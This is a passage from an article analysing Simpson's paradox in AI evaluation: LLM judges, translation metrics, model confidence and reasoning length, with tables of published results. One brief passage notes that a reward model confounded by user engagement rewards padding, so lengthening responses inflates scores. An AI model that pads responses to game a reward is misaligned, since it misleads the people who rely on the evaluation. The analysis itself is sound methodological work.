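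*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) describes a translator in this position. The paper measures accuracy by the probability of the source sentence given the translation, and fluency by the probability of the translation on its own. By Bayes' rule, the product of the two is proportional to the probability of the translation given the source. If the translator considers only translations that nearly maximize this last probability, the product is nearly constant, so accuracy must fall as fluency rises. Selection may not fully explain the trade-off, since most source sentences in the paper's higher-dimensional simulations showed one even without selection. The translator does face a real choice among the remaining translations, but the trade-off among them doesn't show that making a translation more fluent would make it less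 accurate.

### Objections to the causal account

The back-door rule gives the right answer only if the graph is right. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of a response's content and its length, while human preference depends on content alone. The reward model is given the length but only a noisy measure of the content. Because length carries some extra information about content, the model learns a positive weight on length, and padding a response then raises its reward. A causal adjustment brings the weight close to zero, which is correct here because the simulation assumes that length has no effect on preference. Whether this assumption holds for real responses is an open question, and the results of Bu and colleagues suggest that it fails for some prompts.

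Armistead (2014), in *Resurrecting the Third Variable*, argues that Pearl was too quick to reject stratifying by variables such as blood pressure in the example. On this view, a third variable can provide information about the relation, the study's design or unmeasured variables, whatever its causal role. Sometimes neither the pooled nor the stratified figures are trustworthy, and sometimes both are informative. Much of this is compatible with the back-door rule. Pearl also describes graphs in which neither set of figures is right because another confounder remains, and the figures stratified by blood pressure are the right ones for the chemist's question. They can also help with a later decision. Christensen points out that an untreated patient who turns out to have low blood pressure could still switch to the drug, whereas a farmer with a short plant can't change the seed. Armistead's argument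 is a good reason to report both sets of figures, but the doctor's first decision still depends on the total effect.

Christensen also raises a problem with how researchers collected the data. All four combinations of treatment and group contain a multiple of ten cases, which suggests someone fixed these numbers in advance. If researchers had deliberately recruited 30 treated patients with normal blood pressure and 10 with low blood pressure, the counts would not show how often the drug normalizes blood pressure. The pooled rates could then mislead the doctor even if the mediator graph were correct. Test sets with a fixed number of long and short responses have the same problem.

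Researchers also disagree about who deserves credit for the causal explanation, though this historical dispute doesn't affect which table to use. In *The Simpson's Paradox Unraveled* (2011), the epidemiologists Hernán, Clayton and Keiding discuss a second example from Simpson's 1951 paper, about a pack of playing cards. Two unrelated features of the cards become associated when the pack is divided by a third feature that both affect. This third feature is a collider, whereas sex in Simpson's medical example is a common cause, and Simpson considered the combined table the sensible one for the cards. Hernán and colleagues hold that others had explained such discrepancies in causal terms half a century before Simpson. Pearl replies that neither Simpson nor earlier writers had the vocabulary to do so.

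Some reversals have no causal explanation. Dong, Cai and Zhao find it somewhat ad hoc to require that Simpson's paradox be causal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them on reversals that arise from chance associations in small samples. With only four responses per prompt, a negative relation within a prompt may well be due to chance, and an analyst should rule this out before drawing a causal graph.

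Yuan and colleagues help sort out these objections by separating the question of why a reversal surprises people from the question of which figures they should use when they have to act. Pearl offers a causal answer to both. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, challenge the first answer with two bags of marbles. In each bag, the ratio of red to blue is higher among the big marbles than among the small ones, but the order can reverse when someone pours both bags into one box. This is surprising even though no causation is involved, and only 12 percent of the students in their survey correctly answered a question about such ratios. The example weakens Pearl's explanation of the surprise, but it gives the doctor no reason to choose differently.

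### Prediction and selection without a causal claim

Predicting quality doesn't require a causal graph, and many evaluation tasks, like Blyth's guessing game described earlier, only require prediction. When a developer wants to find the good responses in a set already generated, any feature correlated with quality can help, whether or not it causes quality. In the simulation with user engagement, the positive weight on length improves predictions for responses produced in the same way as before. It does harm only when someone starts padding responses to raise their scores.

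Christensen recommends basing predictions on the information available at the time of the choice. This means using the within-prompt relation for best-of-n selection and the pooled relation for filtering a large pool, and neither case requires a causal graph. If a variable can't be observed before the choice, such as how tall a plant will grow, which is unknown at sowing, Christensen recommends averaging over its likely values, weighted to match the population the prediction is for. A test set with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts therefore needs reweighting if most users send easy ones.

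Selection of this kind leaves the responses unchanged. Training a language model to raise a score changes its responses, and a relationship that held among the old responses may not hold among the new ones, so Landesberg limits the analysis to a single round of selection with a fixed judge. Once a developer trains on a score, the question becomes causal again, because they need to know whether the changes that raise the score also improve the responses.

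## Judge, metric and confidence scores that mostly reflect the prompt

Some prompts are easier than others. Almost every response to a question about the capital of France is good, while most responses to a request for a new mathematical proof are bad. A scorer that reflects only how easy each prompt is will agree with human raters in pooled data, even if it ranks the responses to any one prompt no better than chance. Researchers have found this pattern in LLM judges, in translation metrics and in language models' confidence in their own answers. In these cases, pooling inflates a relation or changes how the scorers rank. None clearly reverses the sign, because the relation within prompts is weak or absent rather than negative.

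Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a small example. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the easier question and one right on the harder one. A scorer gives 1 to every answer to the easier question and 0 to every answer to the harder one. If we draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random from all twenty, the correct one gets the higher score 90 percent of the time, counting each tie as half. Statisticians call this probability the AUROC, which is 0.5 for a useless scorer and 1 for a perfect one. If both answers must come from the same question, they always tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

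### An LLM judge on 5,000 prompts

The judge that Landesberg tested chose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Two responses came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given the same instructions both times, one from that model given different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

Recovery uses the reference ratings to measure how much of the possible gain the judge achieved:

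recovery = (rating of the judge's choice − rating of a random choice) / (rating of the best response − rating of a random choice)

Each term is an average over prompts, and the judge chooses at random when several responses share its highest score.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Between-prompt variance share, judge's scores | 74% |
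| Between-prompt variance share, reference ratings | 81% |
| Correct order, among pairs without ties | 67.6% |
| Best response chosen | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Guessing would find the best response about 25 percent of the time, so 31.6 percent is a small improvement. The decomposition formula shows why the pooled correlation looks so much better than this. It implies a between-prompt correlation of about 0.53:

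0.47 ≈ 0.53 × √(0.74 × 0.81) + 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.41 + 0.06

Suppose the judge's within-prompt correlation changed while everything else in the formula stayed the same. At zero, the judge would be useless for ranking responses to the same prompt, but its pooled correlation would still be 0.41. At 1, the pooled correlation would rise only to 0.63. At −1, the judge would reliably choose bad responses, yet its pooled correlation would be +0.19, which is a sign reversal. The real judge is far from that point, since the 95 percent confidence interval for its within-prompt correlation runs from 0.23 to 0.30.

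If scores and ratings follow a normal distribution within each prompt and never tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. A response's expected rating is then the correlation multiplied by its score, with both measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average, so the top-scoring response is expected to achieve that same fraction of the best response's advantage. A correlation of 0.27 should therefore bring 27 percent recovery, but this judge recovered only 21 percent. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and departures from the normal model. Landesberg also estimates that 50 percent recovery requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42. This is a rough guide at best, because the same set of estimates puts the requirement for 25 percent recovery at 0.17, and this judge fell short of 25 percent with a correlation of 0.27.

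### Where the reference ratings come from

Landesberg took the reference ratings from an earlier project and describes them as proxies for true quality. They probably came from GPT-5 rather than from people. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same collection, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, the four kinds of response listed above and a fifth, deliberately unhelpful kind. In that project, GPT-5 supplied the reference ratings and GPT-4.1-nano, a model about 16 times cheaper, was the judge.

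If the ratings are the same, it is unclear what the 0.47 measures. Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 as the judge, running at temperature 0, but Landesberg and Narayan report that this setting wasn't available for GPT-5 when they ran their experiments. Either GPT-5 was being compared with itself, or the judge's scores came from a smaller model. Two other results from Landesberg suggest a smaller model. In a separate test against ratings from the newer GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had a pooled correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, almost the same as the main judge, although its recovery was only 2 percent. In a pilot with 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8 percent of the possible gain by scoring responses one at a time, nearly four times as much as the main judge. The arithmetic of the gap is the same whichever model produced the scores, but the figures can't be used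 to judge how well GPT-5 agrees with people.

Noise in the ratings may also account for part of the gap. Landesberg and Narayan collected one GPT-5 rating per response at temperature 1, so a second rating of the same response could have differed. Averaging four responses removes three-quarters of the noise variance from a prompt's mean. That three-quarters stays within prompts, where the ratings have only 19 percent of their variance. If noise made up 5 percent of the total variance, it would make up about a fifth of the within-prompt variance. Removing it would raise the within-prompt correlation from 0.27 to about 0.30 and hardly change the between-prompt correlation. Most of the gap would remain, but the real amount of noise is unknown because each response has only one rating.

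### Ties and pairwise judging

The judge gave both responses the same score in 66.5 percent of same-prompt pairs, while the reference ratings tied in only 16.1 percent. In 99 percent of prompts, at least two responses shared the judge's highest score, so chance nearly always affected the final choice. Counting each tie as half right lowers the judge's accuracy on pairs from 67.6 to 55.2 percent.

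Landesberg blames the judge's coarse scale of about 20 values, but in the paper's own simulation, replacing a continuous scale with 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6 to 54.9 percent. How much the judge's score changes with quality matters more. When a response's reference rating was 10 points above its prompt's average on a 100-point scale, its judge score was only 1.8 points above average. If the 20 values are evenly spaced, they are about five points apart, so a 1.8-point difference will often be lost to rounding. Repeated scoring supports this. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each response reduced ties for first place from 99 to 29 percent of prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent.

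Another way to avoid ties is to show the judge two responses together and ask which is better. Landesberg compared this with separate scoring on 7,000 pairs.

| Method | Ties | Accuracy, with ties counted as half right | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise choice | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Among 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference ratings differed, the pairwise method chose a winner 97.9 percent of the time, with 78.5 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 66.3 percent when the reference ratings were close and rose to 94.1 percent when they were far apart. These results suggest that separate scoring hid a preference that the judge could express when asked to compare the pair directly.

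Both recovery figures are higher than they would be on ordinary candidates, because 500 of the pairs were controls that matched a normal response with a deliberately unhelpful one. These pairs are easy to judge and differ greatly in quality, so each correct choice adds a lot to recovery. The controls appear in both rows and don't explain the difference between them, but a difference in judges might. If the separate scores came from a smaller model and the pairwise choices from GPT-5, the second row reflects a stronger judge as well as a different method. It may also reflect GPT-5's agreement with its own earlier ratings.

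When Landesberg used the same model for both methods, pairwise judging did worse. Fully comparing four candidates takes six pairwise calls, while scoring them separately takes four. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2 percent of the possible gain with separate scores and 12.3 percent with pairwise choices, which used more than twice as many tokens. In the 40-prompt pilot, GPT-5 recovered 79.8 percent with separate scores and 68.6 percent with pairwise choices. An analysis of 3,741 prompts gave the opposite result, with recovery rising from 20.7 to 51.3 percent, but it reused the pairwise data from the larger test, and only 0.02 percent of prompts had all six comparisons. Pairwise judging clearly reduces ties, but it is still uncertain whether it improves a choice among four responses.

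### Other judges and other candidates

Landesberg repeated the main analysis with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

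The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. GPT-5.2's large lead may partly reflect its close relation to GPT-5, if GPT-5 supplied the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks above GPT-4.1-mini on the pooled correlation but below it on the within-prompt correlation, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also recovered slightly more of the possible gain, so the judge with the higher pooled correlation was the better selector here. This can happen because a correlation gives most weight to large differences in quality, while best-of-n selection depends only on which response ranks first.

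Rescaling a judge's scores can raise the pooled correlation without changing any decision. Landesberg fitted a curve that converts each judge's scores into predicted ratings without reversing their order. This raised the pooled correlation by 23 percent on average and changed recovery by only −0.3 percentage points. Adding response length to the prediction raised the pooled correlation by 38 percent and recovery by 2.6 percentage points. But the judges then ordered fewer pairs correctly, because length broke ties without reliably favoring the better response.

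The correlation also depends on which candidates are compared, even within prompts. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the main judge's pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and its recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent. The judge was no better at ranking the original four responses, but the added one was easy to tell apart from them. This inflation comes from within prompts, so subtracting each prompt's average doesn't remove it. The original four were unusually hard to separate, since two came from the same model with the same instructions.

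The gap was smaller on 512 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, where the reference was whether the answer was correct. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation 0.30, but recovery was still only 30 percent. Only 30 percent of the variance in correctness was between problems, so pooling raised the correlation less. This test is better evidence that the gap is real because it doesn't depend on the disputed ratings. Landesberg also tried the common practice of sampling all four responses from one model. The pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation 0.29 and recovery 2.2 percent, but these figures are very uncertain because there were only 24 prompts.

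### Translation metrics that never use the translation

Machine translation provides a cleaner test, because researchers have built scorers that cannot rank translations of the same sentence. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced these "sentinel" metrics to check the methods that the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) uses to rank automatic metrics. One of them, Sentinel-src, is the source-only metric mentioned earlier. According to *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), Perrella and colleagues trained it to predict human quality ratings from the source sentence alone, so that it would learn which source features go with good or bad ratings. Another sentinel receives only a human reference translation. It also gives every translation of a sentence the same score, because they all share one reference.

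DiIanni and Deutsch included three sentinels in their analysis of 26 metrics on the 2024 English–German data. Professional annotators had marked the errors in each translation, and the human score was the total penalty for those errors, with larger penalties for more serious ones. The right-hand column gives DiIanni and Deutsch's preferred measure for translations of the same segment, usually a sentence or short passage.

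| Metric | Pooled correlation (rank) | Within-segment correlation (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 (1) | 0.443 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 (9) | 0.322 (7) |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.306 (10) | 0.223 (16) |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) |
| Sentinel, reference only | 0.246 (15) | 0.000 (25) |
| BERTScore | 0.201 (18) | 0.241 (15) |
| BLEU | 0.149 (22) | 0.151 (23) |
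| chrF | 0.142 (25) | 0.192 (21) |

BERTScore compares the meanings of words in a translation with those in a reference, and chrF counts matching sequences of characters. Both correlate positively within segments, so they help somewhat in choosing between translations. The source-only sentinel doesn't help at all, yet it beats both of them in the pooled ranking. Because of this scorer reordering, someone who used the pooled column to pick a metric for best-of-n selection could end up choosing translations at random.

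The sentinel that receives only the translation can detect awkward wording but cannot check the meaning against the source. In the pooled ranking, it comes three places above the source-only sentinel, and both beat BERTScore. Within segments, the translation-only sentinel falls just behind BERTScore. XCOMET, however, ranks first in both columns.

Source sentences can predict translation quality because some are harder to translate than others. Longer texts, for example, have more places for errors. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* tested this on the 2024 data by comparing different source texts translated by the same system. Text length had an average rank correlation of 0.121 with human ratings, compared with 0.175 for Sentinel-src and 0.182 for a retrained version of it. The two language models asked to judge difficulty reached at most 0.104. A metric that is useless for choosing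 between translations of a sentence can therefore be one of the best for finding difficult sentences.

Ordinary metrics may have learned the same shortcuts, because many are also trained on human ratings. Perrella and colleagues raise this concern about the leading metrics of the time. The concern is weaker for XCOMET, because DiIanni and Deutsch found that its within-segment correlation is nearly as high as its pooled one, and it couldn't have achieved that from the source sentence alone.

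Pooling can also make a good scorer look bad. DiIanni and Deutsch took the human scores, which rank every translation perfectly, and added a random prompt offset to each segment's scores. This left the order within segments unchanged. Of the four measures of agreement they tested, only the pooled correlation fell as the offsets grew. A metric that ranks well within segments, but whose overall level varies unpredictably between them, would therefore rank lower when metrics are compared by pooled correlation.

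### Confidence in several answers to one question

Language models can also score their own answers. A common way to improve accuracy, called self-consistency, is to sample many answers to a question and take the most frequent one. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it, a method called confidence-informed self-consistency. The weights can help only if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect answers to the same question. If every answer to a question gets the same confidence, weighting doesn't change the result.

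They tested nine models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four data sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning puzzles. They drew 30 answers per question and compared four ways of measuring confidence:

- Verbal binary: the model rates its answer 0 or 1.
- Verbal 0–100: the model rates its answer on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Response probability: the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its response, adjusted for length.
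- P(True): the model rates its answer 0 or 1, and the confidence is the probability it assigns to writing 1.

To compare them, Taubenfeld and colleagues defined within-question discrimination. Take every pair made up of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and calculate the share in which the correct answer has the higher confidence:

within-question discrimination = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence) / (all correct–incorrect pairs from the same question)

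Questions that the model always or never gets right supply no pairs, and questions with an even mix of right and wrong answers supply the most. As written, the formula gives no credit for ties. A method that produces only zeros and ones would tie very often, so the published figures probably include half credit for each tie.

The usual test of confidence scores is whether they are calibrated, meaning that answers given 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured here after a standard adjustment that puts the methods on a comparable scale.

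| Method | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Sampling saved, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal binary | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Verbal 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column shows how many fewer answers the weighted vote needed to match the accuracy of an ordinary vote. With P(True), ten weighted answers did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones on average. The best-calibrated method discriminated worst and saved the fewest answers. But P(True) was second best on calibration and best on everything else, so the table isn't evidence that better calibration makes confidence less useful. Among these methods, of which there are only four, calibration error was a poor guide to which to choose, while within-question discrimination ranked them in order of answers saved.

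Two problems can make a well-calibrated score useless for this task. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe one with a thought experiment. A model gets 95 percent of easy questions and 5 percent of hard ones right, and it reports those figures as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and if the two kinds of question are equally common, the pooled correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.9. But within each question, its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

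The other problem, unrelated to pooling, is that a model can also be perfectly calibrated by reporting its average accuracy for every answer, even though this confidence doesn't distinguish between questions or between answers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found something close to this in five small Qwen models. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28 percent right, stated confidence had about half the calibration error of a score based on agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but was only half as good at separating questions answered correctly from those answered incorrectly. The calibration error was low because the stated values stayed near the average accuracy. Verbal binary confidence may have low calibration error for the same reason. The table above can't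 rule this out, because calibration and discrimination are different kinds of measure. A direct test has to use the same measure within and across questions.

A small gain from confidence-weighted voting doesn't prove that confidence is uninformative. Zhou and colleagues give the example of five answers to a question, four with the same wrong result and one correct. If the correct answer has confidence 2 and the others have confidence 1, confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, but the wrong result still wins the vote by 4 to 2.

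Taubenfeld and colleagues found other evidence that confidence carries a real signal within questions. Two human raters, who knew neither the model's confidence nor the right answers, looked for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses. They found them in 67 percent of the responses whose confidence was low relative to other answers to the same question, and in 33 percent of those whose confidence was relatively high.

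### The same measure at both levels

Zhou and colleagues tested this directly in 2026 with five newer models, two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, rather than asking the model for it. Their best measure was the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens, averaged over the response.

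The AUROC of the logit gap was 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. The pooled AUROC is an average of the two, weighted by the number of pairs. Because 99.05 percent of the pairs came from different questions, the pooled AUROC was 0.799 and barely reflected the same-question AUROC. The different-question AUROC was higher than the same-question AUROC in all 60 combinations of model, data set and confidence measure, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

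Part of this advantage comes from the choice of questions. A question that a model always or never gets right adds nothing to a comparison within questions, but it is easy to place in a ranking of questions by difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that the question with higher accuracy also had the higher average logit gap 74.0 percent of the time across all questions, and 66.6 percent of the time across questions with both correct and incorrect answers. The average within-question AUROC was 0.615, and the confidence interval for the difference between this and the 66.6 percent figure included zero. The difference remained clear for two of the other three measures, which gave weaker results within questions.

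The first 1,000 tokens of a response were enough to rank questions by difficulty almost as well as the whole response did. But short opening passages barely distinguished correct from incorrect answers to the same question, and most of the information about correctness came near the end. This makes sense, because a model that has just begun reasoning has not yet made the mistakes that separate one attempt from another.

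A few results come close to a sign reversal. For one Gemma 4 model, a measure based on the probability of the most likely token had an average within-question AUROC of 0.471, slightly worse than chance. Across questions, the same measure ranked the question with higher accuracy first 61.0 percent of the time. If the 0.471 is real, choosing the most confident answer to a question would slightly reduce accuracy, even though the model tends to do better on questions it answers more confidently. But the 0.471 is an average over three data sets, two of them with only 30 questions, and is too close to 0.5 to establish a negative relation.

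Confidence that a model states in words can do much better than this. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares correct and incorrect attempts at questions of equal difficulty, using four models and nine benchmarks. Stated confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.74, and 0.78 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. A method that also uses records of earlier attempts raised these figures to 0.79 and 0.84. Matching questions by difficulty is a looser control than comparing attempts at the same question, so some differences between questions may remain, but the results suggest that difficulty only partly explains how well stated confidence predicts correctness.

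## Reasoning length and correct answers

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Traces run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and each token adds time and expense, so developers want to know whether longer reasoning leads to more correct answers. In pooled data, longer traces usually come with less accurate answers. This is partly because hard questions tend to produce both longer traces and more wrong answers. Correctness here is a matter of fact, so any preference raters have for long responses does not affect the relation.

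### Difficulty lengthens the trace

Several 2026 papers report that models write more when problems are harder. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that response length increased with difficulty level on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found the same in programming, mathematics and logic puzzles. *m2sv* (2026), a test of matching maps to street-level views, sorted its questions by how long people took to answer them, and Gemini 3 Pro's traces grew steadily longer from the easy group to the hard one. The effect isn't universal, because small models fine-tuned for the m2sv task wrote traces of nearly constant length, even though the training had made them more accurate.

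Difficulty is a confounder of length and correctness. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reports that, in pooled data, wrong traces had a higher median length than correct ones in all 12 combinations of model and data set examined. The difference can be large. For Qwen3-8B on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, the medians were 14,898 words for wrong traces and 5,752 for correct ones. Three of the 12 combinations had only one trace per question, so the effect of difficulty cannot be separated from the effect of length in those cases.

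Their experiment with word limits shows that the method of averaging matters too. They sampled 100 traces for each of 30 problems from AIME 2025 and discarded every trace above a limit. Reported accuracy among the remaining traces rose from 64.5 percent with no limit to 71.7 percent at 12,000 words, then fell to 54.4 percent at 8,000. But about 1,155 traces remained at the 8,000-word limit, and roughly 970 correct traces had fewer than 6,400 words of reasoning. More than 80 percent of the remaining traces must therefore have been correct, so the 54.4 percent can't be the share of correct answers among all of them.

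The most likely explanation is that the paper averages accuracy problem by problem and counts a problem with no surviving traces as zero. At a limit of 2,000 words, the reported accuracy was 6.7 percent, which matches 2 problems in 30. If the paper does average this way, accuracy fell at strict limits because hard problems had no traces short enough to keep, which isn't evidence that short traces are worse. The rise at 12,000 words would be more informative, because removing long traces can raise this kind of average only if the remaining traces for the same problems are correct more often than the removed ones.

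### Ten responses to each question

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) studied both levels in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* by sampling ten responses per question. They used two 1.5-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill and R1-Preview, and two data sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The correlations below are between each question's average response length and its accuracy. For the last column, Su and colleagues sorted each question's ten responses by length and calculated the accuracy at each position.

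| Model and data | Correlation across questions | Mean tokens, correct | Mean tokens, wrong | Most accurate position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | −0.16 | 667 | 842 | Fourth shortest |
| R1-Preview, GSM8K | −0.53 | 1,375 | 3,069 | Second shortest |
| R1-Preview, MATH | −0.68 | 2,460 | 6,106 | Shortest |
| R1-Distill, MATH | −0.72 | 2,907 | 6,521 | Second shortest |

Across questions, longer responses tend to be less accurate in all four combinations of model and dataset. Within a question, accuracy in three of the four rises over the shortest few responses and then declines. For R1-Distill on GSM8K, the correlation of −0.16 is therefore not a good reason to choose the shortest response, which is less accurate on average than the fourth shortest.

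The relation between difficulty and length isn't linear either. R1-Preview wrote 5,846 tokens on average for MATH questions that both models got wrong every time, but 6,646 for questions that only R1-Distill always got wrong. Su and colleagues interpret this as "underthinking", a failure to extend the reasoning on questions beyond a model's ability. Because the relation isn't linear, a linear adjustment for difficulty would leave some confounding. Comparing responses to the same question avoids this problem, whatever the shape of the relation.

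One of their analyses compares responses to different questions, although they present it as evidence about samples for the same question. It groups responses by length rank, taking, for example, the third-shortest response to every question, and correlates length with correctness within each group. Question difficulty can therefore still produce the correlation.

### Did the token limit make long answers wrong?

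Su and colleagues stopped every response at 8,000 tokens. Responses cut off before giving an answer are wrong and are also among the longest, so the limit alone could produce a negative relation between length and correctness. They acknowledge this possibility in an appendix.

The averages can't rule out the 8,000-token limit as the main cause of the length difference in any of the four cases. A rough calculation can assume that the wrong responses that finished were as long as the correct ones, and that the rest stopped at the limit. On MATH, the limit would then explain the whole difference in average length if it cut off 66 percent of R1-Preview's wrong responses and 71 percent of R1-Distill's, which is plausible when wrong responses average over 6,000 tokens. On GSM8K, the required shares are 26 percent for R1-Preview and only 2 percent for R1-Distill.

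The limit on response length can't fully explain the pattern within questions, because it doesn't explain why the shortest response was less accurate than the next few in three of the cases. The cause of the decline among the longest responses is less certain. Su and colleagues attribute it partly to errors that arise as reasoning continues, but a response cut off by the limit may contain no error. Rerunning the unfinished responses with a higher limit would help distinguish the effect of such errors from that of the limit.

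### Shorter traces of the same question

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied ten models, including Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1 and GPT oss 120B. They used 300 competition problems from HARP and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, with 16 traces per question. On both data sets, the within-question correlation between length and correctness was negative for most models, so shorter traces tended to be more accurate. A regression with a separate baseline for each question gave matching results.

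This is better evidence than a pooled correlation, but temperature may still be a confounder. For nine of the models, the 16 traces came from four different temperatures, which could affect both the length of a trace and whether its answer is correct. Claude 3.7 ran only at temperature 1, so its results don't have this problem.

Feng and colleagues also measured review, the share of a trace spent checking or restating earlier work. Most models were more accurate when they reviewed less. But on mathematics, Claude 3.7 was more accurate when it reviewed more, so an average over the ten models would misdescribe it. On GPQA-Diamond as a whole, Claude 3.7's accuracy had no significant relation to length or review, but a relation appeared among the questions labeled Hard Graduate. Pooling difficulty levels may have hidden this relation, or it may be a chance result, since the paper tests many combinations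 of model, measure and difficulty level.

A third measure, the fraction of steps that belong to abandoned attempts, gave the most consistent results. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 diagram the steps in each trace and mark those in abandoned attempts. The fraction was negatively related to accuracy in all ten models on both data sets. Length may therefore predict errors mainly because abandoned attempts make traces longer.

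They then ran two experiments that they describe as tests of causality. In the reranking experiment, they sampled 64 traces per question and kept the one with the fewest failed steps, the least review or the shortest length. On AIME 2025, choosing by failed steps raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percent over a random choice. Choosing by length gave most models a smaller gain and didn't help GPT oss 120B. These results show that the measures are useful for selecting traces, but not that shortening a trace would make it more accurate.

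Reranking also failed on a further set of HARP problems, where choosing the shortest trace from the Qwen models reduced accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that these problems were in Qwen's training data, but a memorized answer should be right more often than wrong. Some outputs may instead have had empty or broken traces, which would rank first for both shortness and lack of review. Either way, a correlation over 16 traces doesn't guarantee that the most extreme of 64 traces is a good choice.

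In the editing experiment, Feng and colleagues intervened directly on the traces. They took 240 traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut each one just after a failed attempt, and had the model continue from there eight times. They compared these continuations with ones where the failed attempt had been deleted or replaced with a short summary.

| Model and attempt | Attempt kept | Attempt deleted | Attempt summarized |
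|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT oss 120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT oss 120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed attempt raised the share of correct answers by 8 to 14 points. Since the question and the preceding steps were the same, difficulty can't explain the gain. But deleting the attempt changes the trace's content as well as its length, and replacing it with a summary (third row) removed most of the text but produced little of the gain. All 240 traces had gone wrong, so their dead ends were probably more harmful than typical ones.

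### Questions that a model sometimes gets right

In *To Think or Not to Think* (September 2026), He, Zhou and colleagues reported results separately by difficulty. They drew 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a limit of 16,384 tokens. They measured each response's length relative to the correct responses to the same question.

On questions that a model got right more than 25 and at most 75 percent of the time, accuracy was highest for responses near or slightly below the average length of correct responses, and lower for much shorter or much longer ones. Length made little difference on easier or harder questions, where accuracy was respectively high or low at every length. Three models from other families showed broadly similar but less clear patterns.

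Part of this contrast follows from arithmetic. If a model gets a question right 98 percent of the time, dividing its responses by length can't reveal a large difference in accuracy. The middle group is also small. It contained between 20 and 82 questions, depending on the model and data set, based on the counts that He and colleagues give for the other two groups. The curve for the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K is based on 25 of 1,319 questions.

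He and colleagues used the finding in training. For each question, their method compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of 16 responses, then rewards shorter or longer responses depending on which half was more accurate. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this brought average accuracy on four benchmarks to 57.4 percent with about 6,900 tokens per response, compared with 54.8 percent and about 7,800 tokens when training on correctness alone. Always rewarding shorter responses worked less well. Responses got shorter at first, but the wrong ones grew long again later in training. These results suggest that whether shorter or longer responses are better depends on the question, which a single correlation can't show.

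### What disappears with the uniform questions

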